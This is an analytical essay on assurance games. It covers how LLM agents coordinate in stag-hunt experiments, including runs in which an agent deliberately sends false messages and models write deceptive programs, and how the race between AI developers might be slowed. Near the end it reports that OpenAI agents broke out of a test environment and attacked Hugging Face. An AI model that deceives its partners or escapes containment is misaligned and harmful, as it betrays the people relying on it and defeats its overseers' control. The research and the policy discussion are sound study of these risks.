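*If every other program has exactly the same text as this one, join. Otherwise, play safe.*

If everyone submits this program, everyone joins and each player gets 10. If one player submits anything else, the others play safe, so that player gets at most 3. Submitting the program is also no riskier than playing safe, because a player who submits it still gets 3 when somebody else submits something different. The required belief therefore falls from 0.3 to zero for a party of any size.

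The program even works in a prisoner's dilemma. If abandoning the hunt were worth 12, a player who submitted a program that abandons it would still get only 3, because the others would read the program and stay at home. The conditional pledge described earlier has the same effect, but unlike the program, it needs someone to enforce it.

The program is fragile. An extra space in one of a hundred copies would stop the hunt, even though all hundred players wanted it. The program would also play safe against one that always joins, since the text is different. A more tolerant program might run the others to predict their moves, but if they also ran it, none of them might ever finish. Everyone submitting a program that always plays safe is also still an equilibrium, so players have to agree on the better program first.

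Applying this to language models is harder because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which another agent can compare with its own but can't easily interpret. Two identical models may also give different replies by chance. It is therefore safer to have each model write a short program that makes the choice, but every player also needs proof that the program they are shown is the one that will run. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested models in games of this kind in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), and the models wrote some programs that cooperated and others that deceived. These experiments matched programs against one another in small games, so they don't show whether a large group could agree on a program when it needs everyone to take part.

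### When one agent sends false messages

One word can take a mixed group from never hunting the stag to nearly always hunting it, so a false word can do a lot of damage. El Mir and colleagues made one of the four agents say "stag" in every round and then hunt hare. The stag hunt could no longer succeed, so the useful result is how the other three responded.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
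| All honest | 98% | 91% | 85% |
| One false agent | 98% | 43% | 38% |
| Two false agents | 100% | 23% | 33% |

These are the shares of the remaining agents that hunted the stag. With one false agent, they averaged 1.5 points a round, half of what they could have earned by hunting hares. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually gave up on the stag after the first betrayal, but Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually did not. After four failed hunts, Qwen2.5 wrote in its reasoning that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust.

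In another group of four, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, Claude switched permanently to hunting hare in all 17 games in which it faced a false agent. In groups of six, it did so in only 8 of 14. GPT-4o often hunted hare before any agent had betrayed it. In one set of games, it did this in the first round in 8 of 13 cases, and in one of these it reasoned that differences in how the others had capitalised "stag" might be a sign of uncertainty.

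An agent that hunted the stag in only about half the rounds caused losses that the other three could have avoided. If those three had always hunted the stag, they would have averaged about 5 points each, more than the 3 from hares. Instead, their cooperation fell from 97% in the first round to 48% in the last, the hunt succeeded in only 12% of rounds, and they averaged 2.4 points. The unreliable agent ruled out about half of the hunts, and about three quarters of the rest failed because of how the others reacted to it and to each other.

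A more forgiving threshold makes a large difference. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of two, three or five copies of the same model played a stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for a successful joint action, 0 for a failed one and 2 for playing safe. The seven models included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Agents announced their choices in turn, and software secretly reversed some agents' choices, changing both what the others saw and what counted towards the result.

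In groups of five where three had to join, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time with one corrupted agent and 12% of the time with four. If the agents' original choices had counted instead of the reversed ones, it would have succeeded 78% of the time even with four, so most of the drop came directly from the reversals. When all five agents choose the stag, reversing two choices still leaves the three hunters needed, but reversing three leaves only two.

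The agents also responded to the announcements they saw, and were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag after seeing only stag announcements than after seeing only hare announcements. Because Liu and colleagues always corrupted the message and the action together, they could not measure how much harm false messages alone would do.

### One faulty member in a large team

One false agent made success impossible in a group of four that needed every member to take part, while a group of five that needed only three did almost as well with one corrupted agent. How many members a group needs matters even more in larger teams. The table shows the chance of success under three arrangements if each agent has a 1% chance of being faulty and all the others do their part.

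| Agents | Everyone needed, independent faults | 90% needed, independent faults | Everyone needed, one fault shared by all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.6% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | over 99.9% | 99% |

With the running example's payoffs, an agent that knew about these independent faults should refuse to join a party of more than 120, even if it were certain that every agent without a fault would join. If a hundred agents need one another, designing the task to tolerate a few failures helps more than making each agent slightly more reliable.

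Kumar and colleagues found a hint of this in a realistic task, producing scientific reports. Four teams worked in sequence, each building on the previous teams' work. Adding a third agent to each team made the reports slightly more accurate but lowered completeness by 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. We can't tell from the experiment whether the extra agents stalled the work or used up the shared budget.

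Agents also need a way to respond once they spot a faulty partner. In the hunts with a false agent, one Mixtral agent correctly identified the false agent in the second round. The Mixtral agent could not replace it or hunt without it, so it chose hares for the rest of the game. Human groups did much better when they could drop unreliable partners, and a team of AI agents would similarly need spare members and a way to bring them in.

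Spare members should preferably run on a different model from the agent they replace, because a fault in the model would also affect its copies. Mixing models protects against that but gives up the advantage that copies have in acting alike. The mixed groups that never hunted the stag when they couldn't communicate did so almost every time once they could exchange a word, so a mixed team depends heavily on honest messages.

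## Is the race between AI developers an assurance game?

Many people describe the race to build more powerful AI as a prisoner's dilemma. The July 2026 Axios news story *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described growing support for a slowdown inside the leading companies and called their position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks losing the race.

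That reasoning fits an assurance game equally well. As with the arms race described earlier, which game it is depends on whether a developer that felt sure all the others had stopped would stop too, or keep going and win the race.

### Races that somebody always wins

The early models left little room for an assurance game. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. The more hostile the teams are, the less a team gets from a rival's success, and at the greatest hostility it gets 0, the same as from a disaster.

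Suppose two very hostile teams start out fully safe. Neither knows its own capability or its rival's, only that each lies between 0 and 1. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but only in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The cut is worthwhile, so both teams keep cutting until the risk of disaster reaches 50%. With five teams, it reaches 80%. If the teams are half as hostile, two stay fully safe, but five still run a 60% risk of disaster.

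Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. When capability varies twice as much, two very hostile teams take no risk if they know nothing about capabilities, but the risk is 33% if each knows its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

In the version where no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, there is only one stable level of safety, which all teams share. The model's parameters determine whether the teams all choose full safety or all cut corners, so trust between them makes no difference. The teams also can't choose to build nothing, because the model assumes that one of them always wins.

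Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the idea to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). When one company spends less on safety to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to do the same. Askell and her co-authors write that this situation has a single equilibrium, as a prisoner's dilemma does. But their definition of a collective action problem requires only that each player gains by defecting given what it expects the others to do, while the usual definition requires each to gain whatever the others do. Their definition therefore also covers an assurance game stuck at its worse equilibrium.

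They list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the others correspond to the four payoffs of a two-player game.

| Factor | Effect on the payoffs |
|---|---|
| Large shared gains from cooperating | Raises R, the payoff if both cooperate |
| Small losses from cooperating alone | Raises S |
| Small gains from defecting alone | Lowers T |
| Large shared losses if everyone defects | Lowers P |

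All four changes reduce how much trust players need to cooperate in an assurance game. But only R and T determine whether the game is an assurance game, because a company that expects its rivals to be careful compares those two. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of failures, which lowers T. They also warn that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which AI companies may not have.

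### When building alone stops paying

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by philosophy doctoral student Vaughn Papenhausen, gives each side the option of not building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. If neither side builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it loses control of its AI with probability q, and each side then loses D in the resulting catastrophe. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI finished affects the payoffs.

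A side that expects its rival to hold back therefore compares 0 with

(1 − q)W − qD.

Building alone is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

A side that expects its rival to build does better by building too, unless catastrophe is certain. If it holds back, it suffers a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise loses W. If it builds, the probability of catastrophe is still q, but otherwise it is equally likely to win or lose W, which averages 0. The advantage of building is therefore (1 − q)W.

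In the next table, W is 10 and D is 90. Each side gets 0 if both hold back, which is the joint action. The last column shows how sure each side must be that the other will hold back before it makes sense to do the same.

| Chance of catastrophe | Builds alone | Both build | Holds back alone | Required belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Holding back never pays |
| 15% | −5 | −13.5 | −22 | 63% |
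| 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | −45 | −50 | 11% |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma in the first row and an assurance game in the others. Just above the 10% threshold, however, each side must be almost certain that the other will hold back before it is willing to do the same. The minimum probability it must assign to the other's restraint is (1 − q)W/(qD), which falls to one half only when q reaches about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, both sides prefer mutual restraint and would have no reason to leave it, but building is still the risk-dominant choice.

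Papenhausen was replying to people who think restraint is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and that fear of retaliation keeps it from firing. By contrast, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that falls behind cannot retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In Papenhausen's model, the prospect of catastrophe itself deters the builder, who would suffer it too, and a threshold as high as 50% makes sense only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

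Ash also stresses how terrible it would be to lose the race. Papenhausen shows that this never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side can't lose if its rival holds back. But it does mean that each side must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, increasing the harm from losing from 10 to 30 raises the required confidence from 44% to 62%.

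The result also depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. Suppose instead that each side's project carries its own independent risk, so the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. With the same payoffs, building is the best reply to a builder only if q is below about 11%. Above that level, each side should hold back whatever the other does. The race would be an assurance game only if q were between 10% and 11%, and the main disagreement would be about whether the risk was above or below that range.

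The same structure appears in a model of speed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, assume that one of two countries is certain to build AI that can do most human intellectual work. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster, riskier one, and if either goes faster, both bear a cost c. The first country to succeed gets A, the second gets B, and a country that keeps to the normal pace against a faster rival comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. They have a prisoner's dilemma if

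(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and an assurance game if c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains on average by speeding up, before it pays the shared cost.

For example, suppose coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and a slower country still wins 20% of the time. Speeding up is then worth 3. If the shared cost is 2, each country should speed up whatever the other does. If the shared cost is 5, each should keep to the normal pace when it is at least 60% sure that the other will. That threshold is again the gain from speeding up divided by the shared cost, here 3/5.

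### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Neither model explains why the danger should be large enough to matter. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to derive a danger that large from the case for racing. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and infer three dangers from them.

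1. A rival that sees a decisive weapon coming has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Secrecy might prevent this, but a project on that scale would be hard to hide. If rivals can steal the research instead, they may keep pace and the lead disappears.
2. An AI that could defeat the strongest militaries would be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
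3. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

They argue that, given these dangers, each state would rather hold back if the other did, and would race only if it expected the other to race. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

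The three dangers can add up even if each is fairly unlikely. Suppose each has an independent 4% chance of happening and would be as bad as the catastrophe in the table above. The chance of at least one is then 11.5%, just over the 10% threshold. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument makes an assurance game plausible but doesn't establish that the combined danger is large enough to create one.

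They are also optimistic about how much trust is needed for restraint. Their illustrative table gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Two of the other entries seem to be the wrong way round, because as printed a state does better to hold back even when its rival races. With those entries swapped, a state needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

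But in another of their examples, holding back requires far more trust. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. Both examples are assurance games, but an agreement that worked in the first could easily fail in the second.

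### Four kinds of race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states in which one can be ahead. Each state either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which makes its own AI safe but slows its development. A state that pauses can still win. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, losing without one is worth 0. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C.

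The model has four possible outcomes. In the first three, both states race, both pause, or only the one that is behind races. In the fourth, pausing together and racing together are both equilibria, so what happens depends on trust. The next table applies the paper's formulas to five situations and shows which values of C lead to each outcome.

| Situation | Both race | Depends on trust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
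|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| Equal, but racing helps less | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | – | Above 2.2 |
| Equal, but the loser gets 0.3 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | – | Above 5.9 |
| Leader wins 73% if both do the same | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| Leader wins 88% if both do the same | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When two states are equally matched and one races while the other pauses, the racing state normally wins 82% of the time. In the second row it wins only 68% of the time, so it has less reason to take the risk. This change is better understood as luck mattering more and speed less. Roussel and colleagues describe it as greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their model one of the two states always wins.

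A state that is well ahead of its rival will probably win without taking risks, while the rival has little chance unless it takes them. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Two equally advanced states can then pause if they trust each other. If one has a modest lead, the other races anyway, and the leader races to stay in front. If the lead is larger, the leader pauses even though it expects the other to race. Better assurance can't solve the problem when one state leads, because the state behind would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause.

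Unlike Papenhausen's model, this one has a range in which both states pause without needing to trust each other. A state that pauses while its rival races still wins some of the time, and its AI is then safe. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe even if the rival races, whereas in Papenhausen's model a side that holds back alone leaves the danger unchanged. The type of game thus depends partly on whether a careful developer can reduce the risk by staying in the race.

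Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising, citing opinion polls, open letters from researchers and new government safety institutes. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't establish how large C is for the people who decide, or whether it has passed the point at which a pause becomes possible.

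### Do the players agree on the game?

In these models, what players should do depends on how they see the danger and the prize. Someone who thinks the risk is small is therefore in a different game from someone who thinks it is large, even if both work on the same technology. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if equal states believe that racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold below which both race rises from 1.6 to 2.9, although racing also brings less extra speed.

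Papenhausen replies that many of the people in charge do take the danger seriously, and that some company heads have put it at 10% or more. But 10% is the threshold if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and people can disagree about that ratio too. A commenter on the post suggested that winning could be at least as good as a catastrophe is bad, because the winner could use vast resources to promote its own values. The threshold would then be 50% or higher.

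Leaders may also value the prize more than their citizens do. The same commenter pointed out that someone facing death from old age could hope that a fast enough race would let them live almost forever. Papenhausen thought that few government leaders reason this way, though heads of AI companies might. The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap* creates a similar conflict, because the extreme power that threatens a democracy may appeal to the people who would hold it. If the prize is worth three times as much to a leader as to the public, and catastrophe is equally bad for both, the leader's threshold rises from 10% to 25%. At a risk of 15%, the public would be in an assurance game while its leader was in a prisoner's dilemma.

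Another dispute is whether being first would bring a decisive advantage. Roussel and colleagues note that Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have challenged this assumption. In all of these models, a smaller advantage makes restraint easier because there is less to win. But it also weakens Katzke and Futerman's case that a race is so dangerous, because their case assumes a decisive advantage.

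If AI improves gradually, the income that companies earn along the way matters more. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, any of which may bring the breakthrough that ends the race. Suppose speeding up is worth 3 and the shared cost is 5, so that the one-off game is an assurance game. If each round has a 10% chance of a breakthrough, a country that earns 0.23 more per round by going faster has reason to do so even if the other does not. Conversely, if speeding up is worth 5 and the shared cost is 3, an extra 0.23 per round from the normal pace is enough to make restraint an equilibrium. Profits from AI products can therefore determine which game the countries are in, even if they are small compared with the final prize.

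Finally, the players may not know how their rivals assess the risks and benefits. In the earlier case, both sides put the risk at 20% and each needs to be 44% sure that the other will hold back. Suppose each also thinks there is a 50% chance that the other puts the risk so low that it will build regardless. Each must then be 89% sure that a rival who shares its view will hold back, because half of 89% is about 44%. Both sides may therefore race even though both would have preferred to stop. RAND's model leaves out this problem because it assumes that the two countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way.

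### Which facts decide it

We can't tell which game developers are playing just by watching them race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms race even though they expect to lose by it. In the table with W at 10 and D at 90, when both sides build, they lose on average in every row, whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or in the worse equilibrium of an assurance game. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that going fast may not be in developers' own interest, however determined they are to get there first.

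Whether the race is an assurance game depends mainly on how much a developer would gain by going ahead after the others had stopped, compared with its own share of the expected damage. That comparison depends on the chance of catastrophe, how much of the prize the winner keeps, and how much of the harm it bears. *Strategic Preemption* finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to be first, and that liability makes unsafe AI more expensive to deploy. In Papenhausen's model, cutting the prize from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold from 10% to 5.3%, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

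When a developer wouldn't benefit from going ahead alone, developers need assurance about one another only if holding back no longer makes sense once somebody else builds. That depends on whether a second project adds to the danger and whether a careful developer can make the outcome safer.

The answer can also differ from one decision to another. Cobben and colleagues model races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safer practices as stag hunts. A company might gain by releasing a slightly better model while its rivals waited, yet lose by being the only one to build a superintelligence it couldn't control. Both the rewards and the dangers may grow as AI becomes more powerful, so the same companies could move from either game to the other.

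## What would assure many AI developers that the others will hold back?

Even if the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, each developer still has to judge whether the others will hold back. The earlier example with a 20% risk of catastrophe can illustrate this, though its numbers are not estimates. Dividing its payoffs by ten makes winning worth 1, losing to a rival −1 and a catastrophe −9. The risk is assumed to be the same however many rivals build, so they can be treated as a single opponent. If all the others hold back, a developer's expected payoff is 0 if it also holds back and −1 if it builds. If any other developer builds, its expected payoff is −2.6 if it holds back and −1.8 if it builds.

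A developer still needs to be 44% sure that its rivals will hold back, but now that means all of them. If the rivals decide independently, the developer needs to be 85% sure of each one when there are five, and 92% sure when there are ten.

Confidence in some rivals can make up for doubt about another, but only up to a point. A developer that is 95% sure of four of its five rivals needs to be only 55% sure of the fifth. But if it thinks the fifth is only 40% likely to hold back, it should build even if it is certain of the other four.

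The rivals probably don't choose independently, because they read the same news and many of them answer to the same government. If one law or frightening incident would make all five stop together, a 44% chance that they stop would be enough again.

### Wishes, talk and commitments

A developer that says everyone ought to slow down is expressing a wish. A promise to slow down is cheap talk unless the developer would lose something by breaking it. A conditional commitment, to slow down if the others do, would also have to specify how developers can check on each other and what happens to one that cheats. In 2026, developers have often called for a slowdown but have made almost no such commitments.

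In July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

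The signers were asking for the ability to slow down later, but they disagreed about whether to use it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and that Anthropic said its own research showed the need for tools to do so. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not answered when Gold (2026) covered the story for CNN in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

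John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The statement probably did establish common knowledge, but only about what many employees want. A developer deciding whether to hold back needs to know what its rivals will do, and an employee's signature doesn't bind the employer.

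Anthropic had gone further in June, in *When AI builds itself*. The company wrote that if developers had a reliable way to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This has the form of a conditional commitment, but stating an expectation doesn't bind the company, and the means of checking don't exist yet. Anthropic also acknowledged that a credible pause would need rules about what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

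Not everyone believed Anthropic. According to Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus said that the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the call came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. A rival, in China or elsewhere, can't tell from the words alone whether these suspicions are right, because a developer that planned to build anyway would also urge its rivals to stop. In the illustration, such a developer would lose 1 on average if its rivals held back and 1.8 if they built.

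Some AI companies' policies let them adjust their safety requirements if a rival is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. A clause like this limits what a careful company loses by being careful alone, but it doesn't commit the company to restraint if the others show restraint. If every developer had such a clause, one careless rival could free all of them to adjust their requirements.

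In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit such evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

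Later that month, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge of the results, but none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it cannot be legally enforced, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

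### What developers have given up

Developers can persuade each other with actions when words aren't enough, if those actions would set back an insincere developer more than a sincere one. At the end of November, Anthropic said it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

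Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the effect much lower, estimating that the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

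A developer that meant to race could probably still make sacrifices this small. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*), which suggests that investors didn't expect the sacrifices to hurt the company.

OpenAI stopped some of its training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Because OpenAI had good reasons of its own to find out what had gone wrong, its rivals learned little from the pause about whether it would stop for the sake of a joint slowdown. They also have evidence that the race continues, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. On the day of the last release, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused Anthropic,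 the company that talks most about pacing, of racing towards AI that can build itself.

### What a rival could check

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops certain work and notifies the others, who stop related work too. They resume only when they have adequate safeguards. Under this scheme, OpenAI's rivals would also have paused related work in July.

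The scheme gives all developers the same signal, which makes their choices less independent. But rivals see only what a company announces, so a company that tests its own models could choose easy tests, keep quiet about a failure, or carry on after saying it had stopped. Alaga and Schuett therefore also describe a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models, and another in which the law requires developers to test and pause.

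Evaluators inside a company could see much more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They might confirm, for example, that researchers had waited 14 days before using a new model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

However, rivals would learn only what the evaluators passed on, and would have to trust them. The White House accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so reports on two companies might be hard to compare. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A competitor might reasonably doubt Accenture's reports, since Accenture could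 lose that income by upsetting Anthropic.

Inspectors could also monitor the computers used for training. Training the strongest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can run models for customers. Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer has an enormous incentive to continue quietly while others hold back, since it could take the lead.

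In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance by combining these methods, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. A year later, Anthropic also thought verification was possible in principle, citing the 1987 missile treaty, but noted that such regimes took decades to build and that AI developers have less time than that.

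Draft agreements depend on this work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose one in which the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in training, tracks chips and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. They think the plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that more efficient ways of building AI could undermine it. They also accept that the political will is missing.

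Britain's proposal is less demanding. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced subjects don't include a limit on the pace of development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call for a global pact, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

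| Means of assurance | What a rival could observe | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | An announcement that a model failed a test | Hidden failures; work that continues |
| Embedded evaluators | Their findings about work inside a company | Companies that have none; anything they keep confidential |
| Monitoring of chips | Large training runs at known sites | Hidden chips; advances that need little computing |
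| Treaty inspections | Conditions at the sites inspectors visit | Undeclared sites |
| Incident reports and hotlines | What the other side chooses to report | Everything else |

An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose it might reveal a secret project early enough for a developer that held back to restart with an equal chance of winning. If it does, that developer's payoff is −1.8 instead of −2.6, so the possibility of discovery makes trusting the others less risky.

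| Chance of discovering a secret project in time | Required chance that all the others hold back | Required confidence in each of five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 85% |
| 50% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 7% | 59% |

The table leaves out that a developer also has less reason to cheat if it expects its rivals to find out. But they have to find out quickly. If rivals are only a few months apart and it takes half a year to notice that one has restarted, the check provides little protection.

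### Who has to join

Few companies train the strongest models today. Five of the six that signed the White House accord are competing to do so, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells them chips. Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but didn't sign, and Chinese developers were absent. Newer companies such as Thinking Machines could become serious competitors.

A developer that is far behind can't win soon, so the leaders can start holding back without it. But the size of their lead limits how long they can delay the frontier. Suppose their closest followers are nine months behind and keep going at full speed. If the leaders stop, the followers catch up in nine months. If the leaders go at half speed instead, the followers need 18 months, but the leaders make nine months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, they delay the frontier by nine months.

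Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. He wrote in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. On those figures, US companies acting alone could at best gain one year, the low end of what he wants. He hopes to slow China by restricting its access to chips and by stopping its developers from copying American models. If followers depend on copying, they would also slow down when the leaders did, and the lead would last longer. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

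Open-weight models make it harder to keep the group of developers small. Anyone can download one and modify it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Few of these people could afford to train a stronger model from it, so most of them aren't competitors. But each release gives new entrants a better starting point.

Governments can reduce the number of players. If the United States bound all its developers with an enforced law, a foreign developer would have to trust one government instead of five American companies. In the illustration, the confidence it needs would fall from 85% in each company to 44% in that government. Amodei similarly argues for legislation on the grounds that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve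 future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. But Axios notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. A government that wants to win the race has its own reasons to hesitate, so it would need reassurance too.

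Restraint might still begin with a small group and grow, as the successful laboratory groups did. Several companies could adopt the 14-day wait, have evaluators confirm that they all kept to it, and then extend it to 30 days and 60. Newcomers could see the group's record of success before they joined. Lifland likes the 14-day wait partly because it gives a company practice. The laboratory groups, however, didn't have to worry about outsiders. A company that stays out of this group can still cause the catastrophe, so the members have to recruit it before it catches up.

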